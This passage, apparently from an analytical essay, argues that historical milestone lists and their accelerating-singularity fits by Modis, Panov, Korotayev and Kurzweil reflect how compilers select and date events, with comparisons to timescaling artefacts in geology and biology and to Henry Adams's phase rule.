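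The same reasoning also gives roughly Korotayev's constant. The interval after a milestone of age t has a median of t/2, so the rate, one divided by the interval, has a median of 2/t. This is a hyperbola with a constant of 2 and a convergence date in the present. Korotayev's fits had constants of 2.054 and 1.886. (Averaging the logarithms of the rates would give a constant of about 2.7.) His convergence dates, 2029 and 2027, are about 25 years after the lists appeared, but the last interval on the Modis list is 45 years, so a discrepancy of that size could easily be scatter.

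Krug notes an asymmetry that also applies to milestone charts. From one milestone to the next more recent one, age falls by half on average. In the other direction, the average factor by which age increases is infinite, because occasional jumps to far older events are so large. Compilers usually read their lists towards the present, the only direction in which the halving appears.

### Comparing the model with the lists

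Without the Big Bang, Modis's list has 27 milestones and runs from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago. The record model gives ln(2,000,000,000), or about 21, for that range. Panov's version with 20 entries runs from 4 billion years ago to 1991, 14 years before his article, and the model gives 19 or 20. Since the first and last entries define each range, a stricter calculation would raise each expected count by up to two.

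This is surprisingly close for a model with no acceleration and no adjustable parameters, but it is not a demanding test. Chance alone would make the list's length vary by about 4.6 events in either direction, and compilers partly choose the length, as Modis and Boyer did by aiming for 25.

The ratios between successive ages are more informative. Modis's 2003 list has 22 milestones from the first mammals, 210 million years ago, to the Internet, which give 21 ratios when ages are counted from 2000. The median ratio is 2.01, almost exactly what the model predicts, but the spread is far narrower than the model predicts.

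| Ratio of successive ages | Expected from the record model | Modis's list |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Above 4 | 5 | 1 |

If the model were true, the chance of finding no ratio below 1.5 would be about 1 in 5,000. Something has made the milestones more evenly spaced than random records would be.

Compilers' habits produce this regularity, though a believer in the law could also claim it as evidence. Modis grouped neighbouring dates into clusters, which removes small ratios. Spreading events along a logarithmic scale would remove both small and large ones.

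A slightly different rule fits the list much better, still without any acceleration. A compiler working backwards would accept any event that ranks first or second among everything since, but skip events less than 1.5 times as old as the last one accepted. This would give about 24 milestones with a median ratio of 2.1, no ratios below 1.5 and about three in 21 above 4. The two numbers in this rule were free choices, so the fit is not evidence that Modis followed it, but it does show that regular spacing can come from how events are selected rather than from history itself.

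The record model also contradicts the assumption that the milestones are equally important. Each listed event must be more important than every event after it, so the older milestones must be more important than the later ones. In the ten-event example, the listed events have importance 10, 9, 7 and 3, from oldest to newest. If selection produced the short recent intervals, the recent milestones are on the list mainly because there has not yet been time for more important events to follow them.

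### More people, more events

Some of the crowding is probably real, because far more people have lived in recent centuries. *How good were the ancient greats?* (Lewis, 2015) makes this argument for philosophers. If the ability to do great philosophy is distributed randomly among people, the greatest philosophers should be spread over history in the same way as population, with many of them recent.

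*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* had earlier proposed something similar for inventions, at a rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. A world of 250 million people would then have one breakthrough every 200 years, and a world of 6.5 billion would have one about every eight years. This would be a real acceleration in calendar time, even though each person achieved no more than before. The paper suggests, without checking, that population growth explains most of the pattern in the historical period and selection explains a smaller part. Human population can't explain the spacing of the first mammals, flowers and primates.

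The effects of population growth and selection don't simply add up, however. Krug gives a formula for records in a growing population: the probability of a record in any period is that period's share of all the candidates so far. Applied backwards, the formula gives the expected number of milestones between two dates as the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of events since each date. Very roughly, 100 billion people have been born in the past 10,000 years, a tenth of them in the past century. If events are proportional to births, the expected number of milestones between 10,000 and 100 years ago is ln 10, or 2.3, compared with ln 100, or 4.6, if events occur at a constant rate.

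Under the ranking rule, population growth shortens the older part of the list, because each old event has to outrank more later events. Modis's list has five milestones strictly between those dates, which is closer to the number expected at a constant rate, although numbers this small can't rule out either version.

### How compilers really rank events

The assumption that importance is random may also be wrong. Farming has had 10,000 years to change the world and the Internet only a few decades, so older events may have an advantage. Krug calculated the expected number of records when the spread of values widens as a power α of time, which here means age. If importance has a heavy tail, so that a few events far outweigh the rest, this number is still proportional to the logarithm, but multiplied by 1 + αμ, where μ describes the tail. The 80/20 rule that Modis relies on corresponds to a μ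 of about 1.16. An α of 0.2 would then raise the expected length of his list from 21 to about 26 milestones, still spread evenly in the logarithm of age.

The result doesn't hold for distributions with thinner tails, such as the exponential. The number of records then grows as the square of the logarithm, and a list would be denser in the remote past than the published lists are. The record model is therefore fairly robust, but only if a few events are vastly more important than the others, which seems plausible for events such as the origin of life and farming.

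Compilers clearly don't apply the ranking rule as stated. Modis's list includes the first orangutans, 16.5 million years ago, which under that rule would have to outrank farming, writing and everything else that came later. Compilers are much more likely to compare an event with others of roughly the same age and pick the best from each stretch of time. If the stretches lengthen with age, as on a logarithmic ruler, the outcome is similar to that of the ranking rule.

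The model shows that a steady history could easily have produced lists like these, so they do little to distinguish a steady history from an accelerating one. It doesn't show that history has been steady. Evidence on that has to come from series that people measured year by year, without choosing the events. Suppose that a list of this shape had a 90% chance of appearing if history were accelerating and a 60% chance if it were not. Finding one would multiply the odds of acceleration by 1.5, which would barely change the mind of someone who started out doubtful. A second list would add even less if its compiler used the same kind of ruler.

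## Why interval plots come out straight

Kurzweil's log-log charts plot the interval after each milestone against that milestone's age. Milestones from the Milky Way to the Internet fall close to one straight line. This pattern does not need a law to explain it, because both coordinates of every point come from the same list of dates. Combined with the kind of selection described above, that is enough to produce a nearly straight line.

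### Two axes from one set of dates

Suppose one milestone is 1,000 years old and the next is 400 years old. The interval between them is 600 years, the first age minus the second, so the first age affects both coordinates of the point. The next milestone can't lie in the future, so the interval can't be longer than the first age. On log-log axes, every point therefore lies on or below a line of slope 1 where the interval equals the age.

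A point can lie far below the ceiling only if the next milestone is almost as old. For example, a point lies two powers of ten below the ceiling when the ages of the two milestones differ by only 1%. If a list has three evenly spread events per power of ten, each interval is about 54% of the age, which puts the points roughly a quarter of a power of ten below the ceiling. On a chart 18 centimetres tall that covers nine powers of ten, the points would run parallel to the ceiling, half a centimetre beneath it.

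Events evenly spaced in calendar time don't do this. If ten events fall 100 years apart, from 1,000 years ago to 100 years ago, every interval is 100 years and the points form a horizontal line, which meets the ceiling only at its recent end. Putting Modis's intervals in random order would also break their straight line. For example, if the 45-year interval came first, 10 billion years ago, its point would lie more than eight powers of ten below the ceiling.

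The shared dates set an upper limit on the points, but the points lie close to that limit only when a list has events in every power of ten. A compiler who covers a long period with a short list will almost inevitably choose events this way. A list of events spaced five years apart, from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago, would have two billion entries.

Korotayev's charts have the same property, but he plots the rate against the time left before the convergence date, so the upper limit becomes a lower limit with a slope of −1.

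### The R² of a list without a law

The record model assumes that a compiler lists an event only if it is more important than everything that has happened since. The next milestone is then equally likely to have any age between zero and the age of the current one, so the interval between them is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% of the current milestone's age. The intervals therefore vary widely relative to age, but the fit still has a high R².

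The calculation is short. The natural logarithm of a share drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of exactly 1. Nine powers of ten are 20.7 units of natural logarithm, and ages spread evenly over that range have a variance of 20.7²/12, or 35.8. The straight line accounts for the variance of the ages and misses the variance of the shares:

R² = 35.8/(35.8 + 1) = 0.97

Intervals predicted by a fit with this R² would typically be off by a factor of 2.7. If the data spanned only three powers of ten, the same scatter would give an R² of 0.80, and if they spanned two, 0.64. R² here depends in large part on how long a period the list covers.

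The slope is also unsurprising, because the record model gives a slope of 1 for a list with 26 intervals, with a standard error of about 0.035. Korotayev fitted exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 and found their closeness to 1 more impressive than the closeness of the two convergence dates. An exponent of 0.7 or 1.3 would have been better evidence for a law, because the record model would almost never produce it.

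### The lists are too even

Modis's list is more evenly spaced than the record model predicts, as the ratios between successive ages showed, and the published fits reflect this. Korotayev's R² of 0.999 leaves less than a twentieth as much variance unexplained as an R² of 0.97 would.

The difference is easier to see in the share of the remaining time that each interval takes up. If ages on Modis's 2003 list are counted from 2029, the shares range from 34% (first mammals to first flowering plants) to 75% (first stone tools to *Homo sapiens*). Korotayev chose 2029 to make the fit as close as possible, which narrows the range a little. Counted from 2000, the last interval takes up 90%. Even then, fewer than one in 100,000 lists generated by the record model would have all 26 intervals within so narrow a range. Panov's list is nearly as regular, with shares from 38% to 80% when counted from 2027.

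This evenness could come from a law of history, but there are at least three habits of compilers that could also produce it:

- They may divide the logarithmic scale into buckets and take one milestone from each, as Modis did with his clusters.
- They may merge events that lie close together.
- They may look for something to fill a long gap.

The table shows what the first two would produce on a list about as long as Modis's and covering about the same span, if history followed no law and events fell at random along the logarithmic scale. The typical error is one standard deviation of the logarithm, written as a factor.

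| How the list arises | Possible shares of the time left | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record model | 0–100% | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| One random event from each of 27 equal buckets | 0–78% | 1.5 | 0.994 |
| Average of two random dates in each bucket | 0–78%, mostly 27–69% | 1.2 | 0.998 |
| Seven candidates per power of ten, merged if within a factor of 1.5 | 33–100% | 1.3 | 0.998 |
| Modis's actual list | 34–75% | 1.2 | 0.999 |

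Placing one random event in each bucket does not space the events regularly enough, because two neighbours sometimes fall close together on either side of a boundary. Averaging removes most of these close pairs, and Modis averaged about ten dates per milestone. Merging removes them all. It leaves some long gaps, but on a list of this length only one or two intervals would take up more than 75% of the time left, and the actual list has none.

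Adding events to fill the gaps would remove the remaining long intervals. Modis added his own timeline partly because the others had so few recent events. Without the steam engine, modern physics and the transistor as events, the interval from the Renaissance to the Internet would take up 94% of the time between the Renaissance and 2029.

One test can partly distinguish between these explanations. With equal buckets, an event that falls late in its bucket lengthens the step before it and shortens the step after it, so successive steps on the logarithmic scale should have a correlation of about −0.5. The correlation is −0.16 on Modis's list and close to zero on Panov's. With so few steps, each figure is uncertain by about 0.2, but together they are evidence against a rigid grid of equal buckets. They are weaker evidence against Modis's actual buckets, which had unequal widths that he fitted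 to the clusters. The test doesn't address merging, and its results are also compatible with a real law in which each interval takes up a randomly varying share of the time left.

The spacing therefore doesn't show whether merging or a law produced the pattern. In favor of merging, compilers are known to do it, and Modis described doing it. Anyone proposing a law would have to explain why the regularity appears in lists whose compilers grouped the events first. The best remaining argument for a law is that two compilers who worked separately ended up with nearly the same equation.

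### Why two unlike lists give similar constants

Korotayev writes that he had "serious doubts" when he first came across the calculations. He began to take the pattern seriously only when Modis's and Panov's lists produced almost the same hyperbola. He still has many complaints about how they chose, described and dated their milestones.

But one can estimate the constants without looking at the milestones in between. The average scale ratio depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of intervals. If the time left shrinks from T₁ to T₂ in m intervals, then:

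g = (T₁/T₂)^(1/m)

and the constant in the hyperbola is about g/(g − 1).

| | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence date used | 2029 | 2027 |
| Time left at the first milestone | 10 billion years | 4 billion years |
| Time left at the last milestone | 34 years | 36 years |
| Intervals | 26 | 19 |
| Average scale ratio | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Estimated constant | 1.90 | 1.61 |
| Korotayev's fitted constant | 2.05 | 1.89 |

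The estimate for Modis's list is within 10% of the fitted value. The estimate for Panov's list is close to the 1.64 that Bellina and colleagues got with the exponent held at 1.

The constant also changes slowly with the length of the list. Over nine powers of ten, 20 intervals give a constant of 1.55 and 26 give 1.82. A list would need about a dozen intervals to give a constant as low as 1.2, and about 40 to give 2.5. Two people who each divide the history of life and humanity into 20 to 27 steps will therefore get similar constants even if they disagree about every event.

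The convergence dates agree for a similar reason. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 and end in the 1990s, so their last intervals are 45 and 41 years. The fitted date must fall after the end of the list, and with ratios of this size it is usually within about one more interval of that length.

If the lists measured one law, their regularity would allow a quite precise estimate of the scale ratio. The average step is 0.75 units of natural logarithm on Modis's list and 0.97 on Panov's, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06 if the steps are treated as independent. The difference is about three standard errors, which is too large to put down to chance, so the two lists disagree as measurements of a single constant of nature.

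A defender of the law could reply that Panov's steps are longer because he counts only larger transitions. That is plausible, but then the constant depends on how large a transition must be for a compiler to count it, and the similar values are no longer strong evidence for the law.

### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

Soon after Kurzweil's book appeared, the blogger Kevin Drum responded in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He agreed with most of Kurzweil's forecast but complained that one chart of major inventions "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the present. When Drum extended the line to the previous month, it implied that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He asked why the singularity wasn't imminent instead of 40 years away.

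Drum's result follows from the slope. If the interval to the next invention is about half an invention's age, an invention made two weeks ago should have had a successor a week later. The line implies this regardless of what happened in those two weeks.

Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid, because a logarithmic time axis can't go into the future. In his view, one can extend a trend only if time is on a linear axis and after checking that the trend won't level off. He pointed to another of his charts, which shows how long technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use.

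In his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's chart and argued that the singularity would have looked equally close from any date on the line. If Benjamin Franklin (who in fact died in 1790) had drawn the graph in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then. The essay also includes drawings by Philip Winston in which a curve of progress seems to turn vertical at its right-hand edge. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, that part flattens out and a new vertical part appears at the new edge.

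Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the graphs show only past acceleration. He added that by singularity he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and never a point of infinite growth.

Kurzweil is right that the line can't be extended to the present, because a logarithmic age axis never gets there. After ten years ago come one year ago, a tenth of a year ago and so on. He still wants to use the line as evidence of past acceleration, but it doesn't show that either if the same axis lets a compiler get this line from a steady history by choosing events in every power of ten.

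Korotayev avoids the problem with extending the line by measuring time from a fitted future date instead of from the present. His curve can then run through today and give a finite interval. For 2005 it gives about 12 years, where Drum's line gave a week. The milestones on the two charts are broadly similar, and nearly all of the difference comes from moving the reference date by 24 years.

Kelly's argument works for the line on Drum's chart, where the interval is proportional to the age, but The Technium describes the curve as exponential. Steady exponential growth in calendar time would instead level off near the present on a log-log chart. If we delete everything after the steam engine from Modis's list and count ages from 1800, all 23 remaining intervals are between 34% and 93% of the age, and R² is still about 0.998, so Franklin's chart would have looked as straight as Kurzweil's.

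But this is still a modern list with its end cut off. Someone in 1800 would probably have added several eighteenth-century events that later compilers dropped, which would have pulled the fitted date towards 1800. If the acceleration were a real law, a list compiled in 1800 should have given roughly the same convergence date as one compiled in 2000. Kelly's claim is about what people would have put on their lists, and only lists from earlier centuries could settle it.

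Kelly reposted the essay in early 2026, and a reader objected that a smooth curve can't rule out a sudden change in how the world works. Kelly agreed, admitted conflating the two ideas, and said that such a change could come "any day now". The flaw in the chart is a reason to ignore the date it seems to give, but it has no bearing on whether a great transition is near.

### Rates that depend on how long one measures

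Geologists and biologists have argued about a similar problem for more than 40 years. In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 measurements of how fast sediment builds up. Clastic Detritus' *Sediment accumulation rates and bias* (2007), a geology blog post, quotes his main finding that the rates varied by at least 11 orders of magnitude and that the average rate fell as the time span of the measurement grew.

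If a river drops 10 centimetres of mud in a one-day flood once a century, the deposition rate is about 36 metres a year when measured over the day of the flood, but one millimetre a year when measured over the century. Schumer and Jerolmack (2009), in *Real and apparent changes in sediment deposition rates through time*, explain the general pattern by noting that longer measurements include longer pauses in deposition. Sedimentation will therefore seem to have sped up towards the present if the only recent measurements are brief and the only ones from the distant past are long averages.

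In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich described the same relationship in the evolution of animals' bodies. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, found it in every kind of evolutionary rate they reviewed, including changes in DNA and body form and the formation of new species. They considered whether evolution might really be accelerating, but had good reason to doubt it, because fossils also show high rates over short intervals in the distant past. The measured rate therefore depends on the length of the interval, not on how recent it is.

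A milestone list can't be used for that check, because all its short intervals are recent, but the timelines behind Modis's list can. They contain 34 entries dated between 2.8 million and 1 million years ago, or about one every 50,000 years. Even if half are duplicates, that is about one every 100,000 years. The finished list has only one milestone in that period, followed by an interval of more than 1.6 million years. When people look closely at an old period, they find short intervals there too.

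Part of the pattern in biology comes from how the data are plotted. Biologists divide an amount of change by a time to get a rate, then plot the rate against that same time. De Lisle and Svensson (2025) show in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* that this can produce a falling line by itself. The logarithm of the rate is the logarithm of the change minus the logarithm of the time, so the log-log plot has a slope of −1 even if the amount of change has nothing to do with the time. They also found a falling line for changes within a single generation, mainly in harvested fish, although such changes can't reflect evolution from one generation to the next.

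De Lisle and Svensson also compared six datasets and found that the spread of the time intervals alone explained 99.5% of the differences in how rate varied with time. Without one large set of body sizes, the share drops to 39%.

O'Meara and Beaulieu, in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (2024), attribute most of the pattern to measurement error. This error is about the same size whether the two bones being compared are a century or a million years apart. Dividing it by a short time gives a large false rate, and dividing it by a long time gives a small one, so the false rates form a hyperbola when plotted against time.

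O'Meara and Beaulieu's test uses an idea that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1897. Pearson imagined an imp who shuffles the bones in a collection, so that each skeleton contains parts of different animals. If a biologist then divides the lengths of two leg bones in each skeleton by the length of the same arm bone, the two ratios are still highly correlated. O'Meara and Beaulieu similarly shuffled amounts of evolutionary change among the time intervals and recalculated the rates. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, while models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

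The shuffle would change nothing on a milestone list. The rate is one milestone divided by the interval, and the equal-importance assumption counts every milestone as one, so the amounts being shuffled are all the same. Biologists can avoid the problem by plotting the amount of change directly against time, as De Lisle and Svensson recommend, but Modis and Panov have no separate measurement of change to plot.

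The comparison with biology isn't exact, because Korotayev plots the rate against the time left. Plotting it against the interval itself would give a perfect line by definition. His two axes are therefore less tightly linked than the biologists' are, so the selection of events has to explain more of the straightness. Selection also matters in biology. Reijenga and Close, in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias* (2025), attribute the pattern in fossil series to uneven and incomplete sampling, which is closer to what happens when a compiler keeps a few events and drops the rest. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), which compares 573 rates of cultural change with 503 biological ones, discusses the effect for both kinds of rate.

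A trend can still be real when its two axes share a variable. Schlager, Marsal and colleagues (1998), in *Sedimentation Rates, Observation Span, and the Problem of Spurious Correlation*, warned that plotting a rate against its own time span can produce correlations of 0.7 or more even from random numbers. They avoided this by sorting the measurements into classes of similar duration and comparing thickness with time in each class. Schlager (1999), in *Scaling of sedimentation rates and drowning of reefs and carbonate platforms*, reported that the trend remained in a test of this kind. From about a month to 100 million years, sedimentation rates fall roughly as one divided by the square root of the time span. This gives a slope of −0.5, whereas plotting alone would give a slope of −1 if thickness and time were unrelated.

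Another remedy is to keep the measuring interval fixed. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that used rolling 100-year windows and found, contrary to expectation, that the rate was not highest at the present. For milestones, this would mean counting events per century. Modis's list has three events from 1900 onwards, one in the eighteenth century and one in the fifteenth, which are too few to fit a trend to. The compiler would also still have chosen which events to count.

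## How one anchor event moves the forecast date

A convergence date depends mainly on the last few milestones, because only they are close enough to it for small changes in their dates to matter. On Modis's 2003 list, moving the date of the Milky Way's origin back by three billion years changes the convergence date by less than a year. Moving the Internet's date by five years changes the convergence date by about five years if the fit uses the whole list, and by 250 years if it uses only the last three milestones.

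### The three-event formula

In a geometric series, the time left after the last milestone is the last interval divided by g − 1. If the last three milestones fall in the years a, b and c, then g is (b − a)/(c − b), and the convergence date is:

t* = c + (c − b)² / ((b − a) − (c − b))

The recent milestones on Modis's list are the Renaissance (1461), the steam engine (1775), modern physics (1900), DNA and the transistor (1950) and the Internet (1995). The intervals between the steam engine, modern physics and DNA are 125 and 50 years. If later intervals keep shrinking by the same ratio, the series converges 50²/75, or about 33, years after 1950, which is about 1983. The table shows the results for other choices of milestones.

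| Three milestones | Intervals (years) | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| 1461, 1775, 1900 | 314 and 125 | 1983 |
| 1775, 1900, 1950 | 125 and 50 | 1983 |
| 1900, 1950, 1975 (personal computer) | 50 and 25 | 2000 |
| 1900, 1950, 1990 (first web browser) | 50 and 40 | 2150 |
| 1900, 1950, 1995 (Internet) | 50 and 45 | 2400 |

The first two rows agree to within a year. Someone who drew up this list in the 1960s would have had good reason to trust the 1983 convergence date and would have expected the next milestone in 1970. Modis's next milestone came in 1995, 25 years later than expected, and including it moves the convergence date by more than four centuries.

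The last three rows differ only in which event represents the computer age. Someone compiling the list with no knowledge of curve fitting could reasonably pick the personal computer, the web or the Internet, but the choice determines whether the series converges in 2000 or in 2400.

### When the last two intervals are nearly equal

The formula divides by the difference between the last two intervals. When these intervals are nearly equal, a change of a year or two in any date can double the difference or reduce it to zero. If the last milestone in the table fell in 1999, the intervals would be 50 and 49 years and the series would converge in 4400. If it fell in 2000, the intervals would be equal, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no convergence date. If it fell in 2005, the intervals would be getting longer, and the formula would give the year 1400, the date from which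 such a series spreads out.

If the last milestone moves by a small amount, the convergence date moves by (g/(g − 1))² times as much, where g is the scale ratio.

| Scale ratio | Time left, in last intervals | Shift in t* per year of shift in the last milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 years |
| 2 | 1 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 years |
| 1.2 | 5 | 36 years |
| 1.11 (50 and 45 years) | 9 | 100 years |

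When the ratio of each interval to the next is 2 or less, the middle milestone matters at least as much as the last, because moving it lengthens one interval and shortens the other. The first milestone matters least. At a ratio of 2, moving the middle date one year later makes the convergence date four years earlier, while moving the first date one year later makes it one year later.

Suppose a compiler kept 1900 and 1995 but replaced the 1950 milestone with one of the events grouped in it. The structure of DNA (1953) would give a convergence date of 2155. With the first nuclear reactor (1942) or the transistor (1947), the last interval would be longer than the one before, so the series would have no future convergence date.

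The forecast date also depends on which of the two sets of dates in Modis's 2025 article is used. Averaging all the events in each cluster puts modern physics in 1896, the cluster with DNA in 1951 and the Internet in 1995. These intervals are 55 and 44 years, and the formula gives 2171. Averaging only the major events puts the clusters in 1903, 1949 and 1995. Both intervals are then 46 years, so the formula gives no date.

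### How much a fit to the whole list helps

Authors rarely rely on only three events. Panov's method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time left at every milestone. Here is the result for the 27 milestones on Modis's 2003 list, with the same three choices for the last milestone.

| Last milestone | Last three milestones only | All 27 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2000 | 1998 |
| 1990 | 2150 | 2012 |
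| 1995 | 2400 | 2017 |

Fitting the whole list reduces the spread from 400 years to 19, so the widely varying results of the three-event formula are not a reason to reject a careful fit. But the fitted date still moves almost year for year with the last milestone, falling 22 or 23 years after it in all three cases.

This happens because the older milestones, which run from 10 billion years ago to a few centuries ago, tightly constrain the slope of the line. The line puts the 27th milestone a little over 20 years before the forecast date, so the forecast falls roughly that long after whatever event the compiler has put in 27th place.

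Panov writes that his analysis doesn't need accurate dates, so each date on his list could move by up to 30% of its age. He is right about the scale ratio, which comes from the whole list, and about the older dates. But 30% of the age of his last milestone, the information revolution of 1950, is about 16 years. Under the three-event formula, moving that milestone by up to 16 years in either direction would put the convergence date anywhere from 1982 to 2061. Fitting the whole list would narrow this range considerably, though probably not below the milestone's own 16 years in either direction.

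### Why the date falls near the author's own time

With a scale ratio near 2, the formula makes the time from the last milestone to the convergence date about as long as the last interval between milestones. The published ratios for Modis's and Panov's lists make it between 0.6 and 1.05 times as long. Panov's longer list ends in 1991, after an interval of 41 years, and Modis's ends in 1995, after an interval of 45 years. These figures put the convergence date between about 2016 and 2042, without any information about the Cambrian explosion or the invention of writing.

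The last interval is short because compilers end their lists with the latest event they consider important enough, usually one within their own lifetime, and also find another a few decades earlier. A list compiled in 1900 might have ended with printing (1450), the steam engine (1775) and the first public power stations (1882), which would give a convergence date of 1934. Its compiler would have felt as close to the end of the series as Kurzweil's readers did in 2005, much as Kelly argued about every point on the curve.

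A real law could also converge near the present, since people would be most likely to notice it near its end, when milestones came in quick succession. An author would get a nearby date whether or not the law was real, so the closeness of the date isn't evidence either way. It is more useful to check whether lists from different periods converge on the same date. Few people calculated one before the late twentieth century, but there is at least one early example.

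### Henry Adams's phases

Korotayev credits the American historian Henry Adams with the first attempt to calculate a singularity from human history. Adams finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs's work on the phases of matter, such as ice, water and steam. Adams proposed that human thought also passes through phases and changes suddenly from one to the next.

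Adams distinguished a religious phase, a mechanical phase, an electric phase and an "ethereal" phase of pure mathematics and metaphysics. He anchored the others to the mechanical phase, which he started in 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and provisionally ended in 1900, when physicists were struggling to make sense of radium. He assumed that the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of that in the phase before, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. Under this rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one.

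| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300², or 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17, or about 4 years | 1921 |

By this reckoning, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams thought this could be followed by a long stationary period or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, by a change as surprising as that from water to vapour.

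The 90,000 years may have made the rule look plausible to Adams, since he believed that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. But he had little evidence for the squares. He first compared thought to a comet falling towards the Sun, then dropped the comparison because the comet accelerated too slowly. He estimated that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or ten doublings.

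Adams had reached a similar figure in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, where he estimated that the world's coal output had doubled every ten years since 1840. Steady doubling has no convergence date, so the end in 1921 came from the rule of squares and not from anything Adams had measured. In the 1904 chapter, he had recommended squares as simple and convenient and added that "any other formula would do as well".

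Adams also considered the case of a physicist who insisted on extending the mechanical phase by a century, to 2000. The electric phase would then last √400, or 20, years, and the ethereal phase about four and a half, ending around 2025. He called the difference to the last term of the series "negligible". That is correct for the length of the last phase, which grows by about four months, but the series ends 103 years later, almost entirely because of the added century.

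The start date of the mechanical phase hardly affects the forecast. Adams acknowledged that historians could place it anywhere within a margin of two hundred years, depending on whether they thought printing, the telescope or Newton's mechanics was decisive. The series would end in 1924 if the phase began in 1500, and in 1917 if it began in 1700. Adams also suggested that the phase might have ended around 1870, with the dynamo. In that case the series would have ended in 1890, almost two decades before he wrote the essay.

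Korotayev remarks that Adams's second date, 2025, is not far from the 2027 he obtained from Panov's list. The closeness is very weak support for either date, because Adams got 2025 by adding a round hundred years, and adding fifty would have given 1973.

A deeper problem with square roots is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years are also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. A scale ratio is the same in years or months because it divides one length of time by another. The comparison below applies Adams's rule in four units, each time with a mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900.

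| Unit | Religious phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 1.08 million years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |

The length of a year comes from the Earth's orbit, and nothing in the history of thought makes the year a better unit of time than the month or the decade.

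The series doesn't converge either. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so the phases after the ethereal one would last about 24, 17 and 14 months. None would be shorter than a year, so infinitely many phases would take infinitely long. Adams's series ends in 1921 because he named no phase after the ethereal one.

### Several dates from one list

With modern lists, different methods give different forecast dates even when the events stay the same. The table shows the results for Panov's list and Modis's.

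| List | Method | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | Geometric fit, from the origin of life | 2004 |
| Panov | Geometric fit, human history only | 2064 |
| Panov | Hyperbolic fit, Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Hyperbolic fit, Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Modis | Geometric fit | 2017 |
| Modis | Exponential in milestone number | 2020 |
| Modis | Hyperbolic fit, Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Hyperbolic fit, Bellina and colleagues, corrected | 2038 |

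Panov forecasts a date of 2004, plus or minus 15 years. Korotayev's forecast, based on nearly the same events, falls outside that range. Panov's margin reflects how precisely the event dates determine the forecast under a given method, and excludes the uncertainty about which method to use.

The second row comes from Korotayev's slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, which report two dates for Panov's formula. The series gives 2004 if it starts with the origin of life and 2064 if it starts in the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals. The later date implies that intervals shrink by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 in the human part of the list, compared with 2.67 over the whole list. A smaller factor leaves more time between the last milestone and the forecast date. If one law covers all four billion years, both parts of the list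 should give the same date, apart from scatter. Someone who thinks that human history follows its own law would have to prefer 2064.

Korotayev's hyperbola is fitted to the intervals between milestones, while the geometric fit uses the position of every milestone and so gives the last one, the Internet, its own point. In the hyperbola, each interval implies a convergence date, calculated by multiplying the interval by the constant C (2.054 for Modis's list) and adding the result to the date of the milestone that begins it. The 125 years after the steam engine imply 2032, the 50 years after modern physics imply 2003, and the 45 years after DNA and the transistor imply 2042. The fitted date of 2029 is a compromise between these dates and the weaker evidence from older intervals.

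Modis's exponential fit gives 2020 if one counts from the last milestone, but Modis counted from the time of writing and arrived at 2026.

A convergence date can also have already passed when the author publishes it. Panov calculated a date of 2004, published it in English a year later, and concluded that people were living near the end of a four-billion-year cycle of evolution. He regarded the formula as a description of past events and warned against using it for serious predictions of the far future. Korotayev mentions the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 used a different series to place the singularity in 1981 and interpreted the years since as a slowdown. Authors whose date has passed can keep the curve by treating the date as a turning point.

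### Where to put artificial intelligence

The last three milestones on Modis's 2026 list are nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (1949), the Internet (1995), and artificial intelligence (2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT). A historian of technology might instead date artificial intelligence to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning.

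| Date of the AI milestone | Last three milestones only | Whole list |
|---|---|---|
| AI left out | no date | 2010 |
| 2012 | 2022 | 2020 |
| 2023 | 2067 | 2032 |

Moving the date of the AI milestone by 11 years moves the three-event forecast by 45 years and the whole-list forecast by 12. Before AI arrived, Modis had expected the next milestone in 2033. With that date, the three-event formula would have given a forecast of about 2213.

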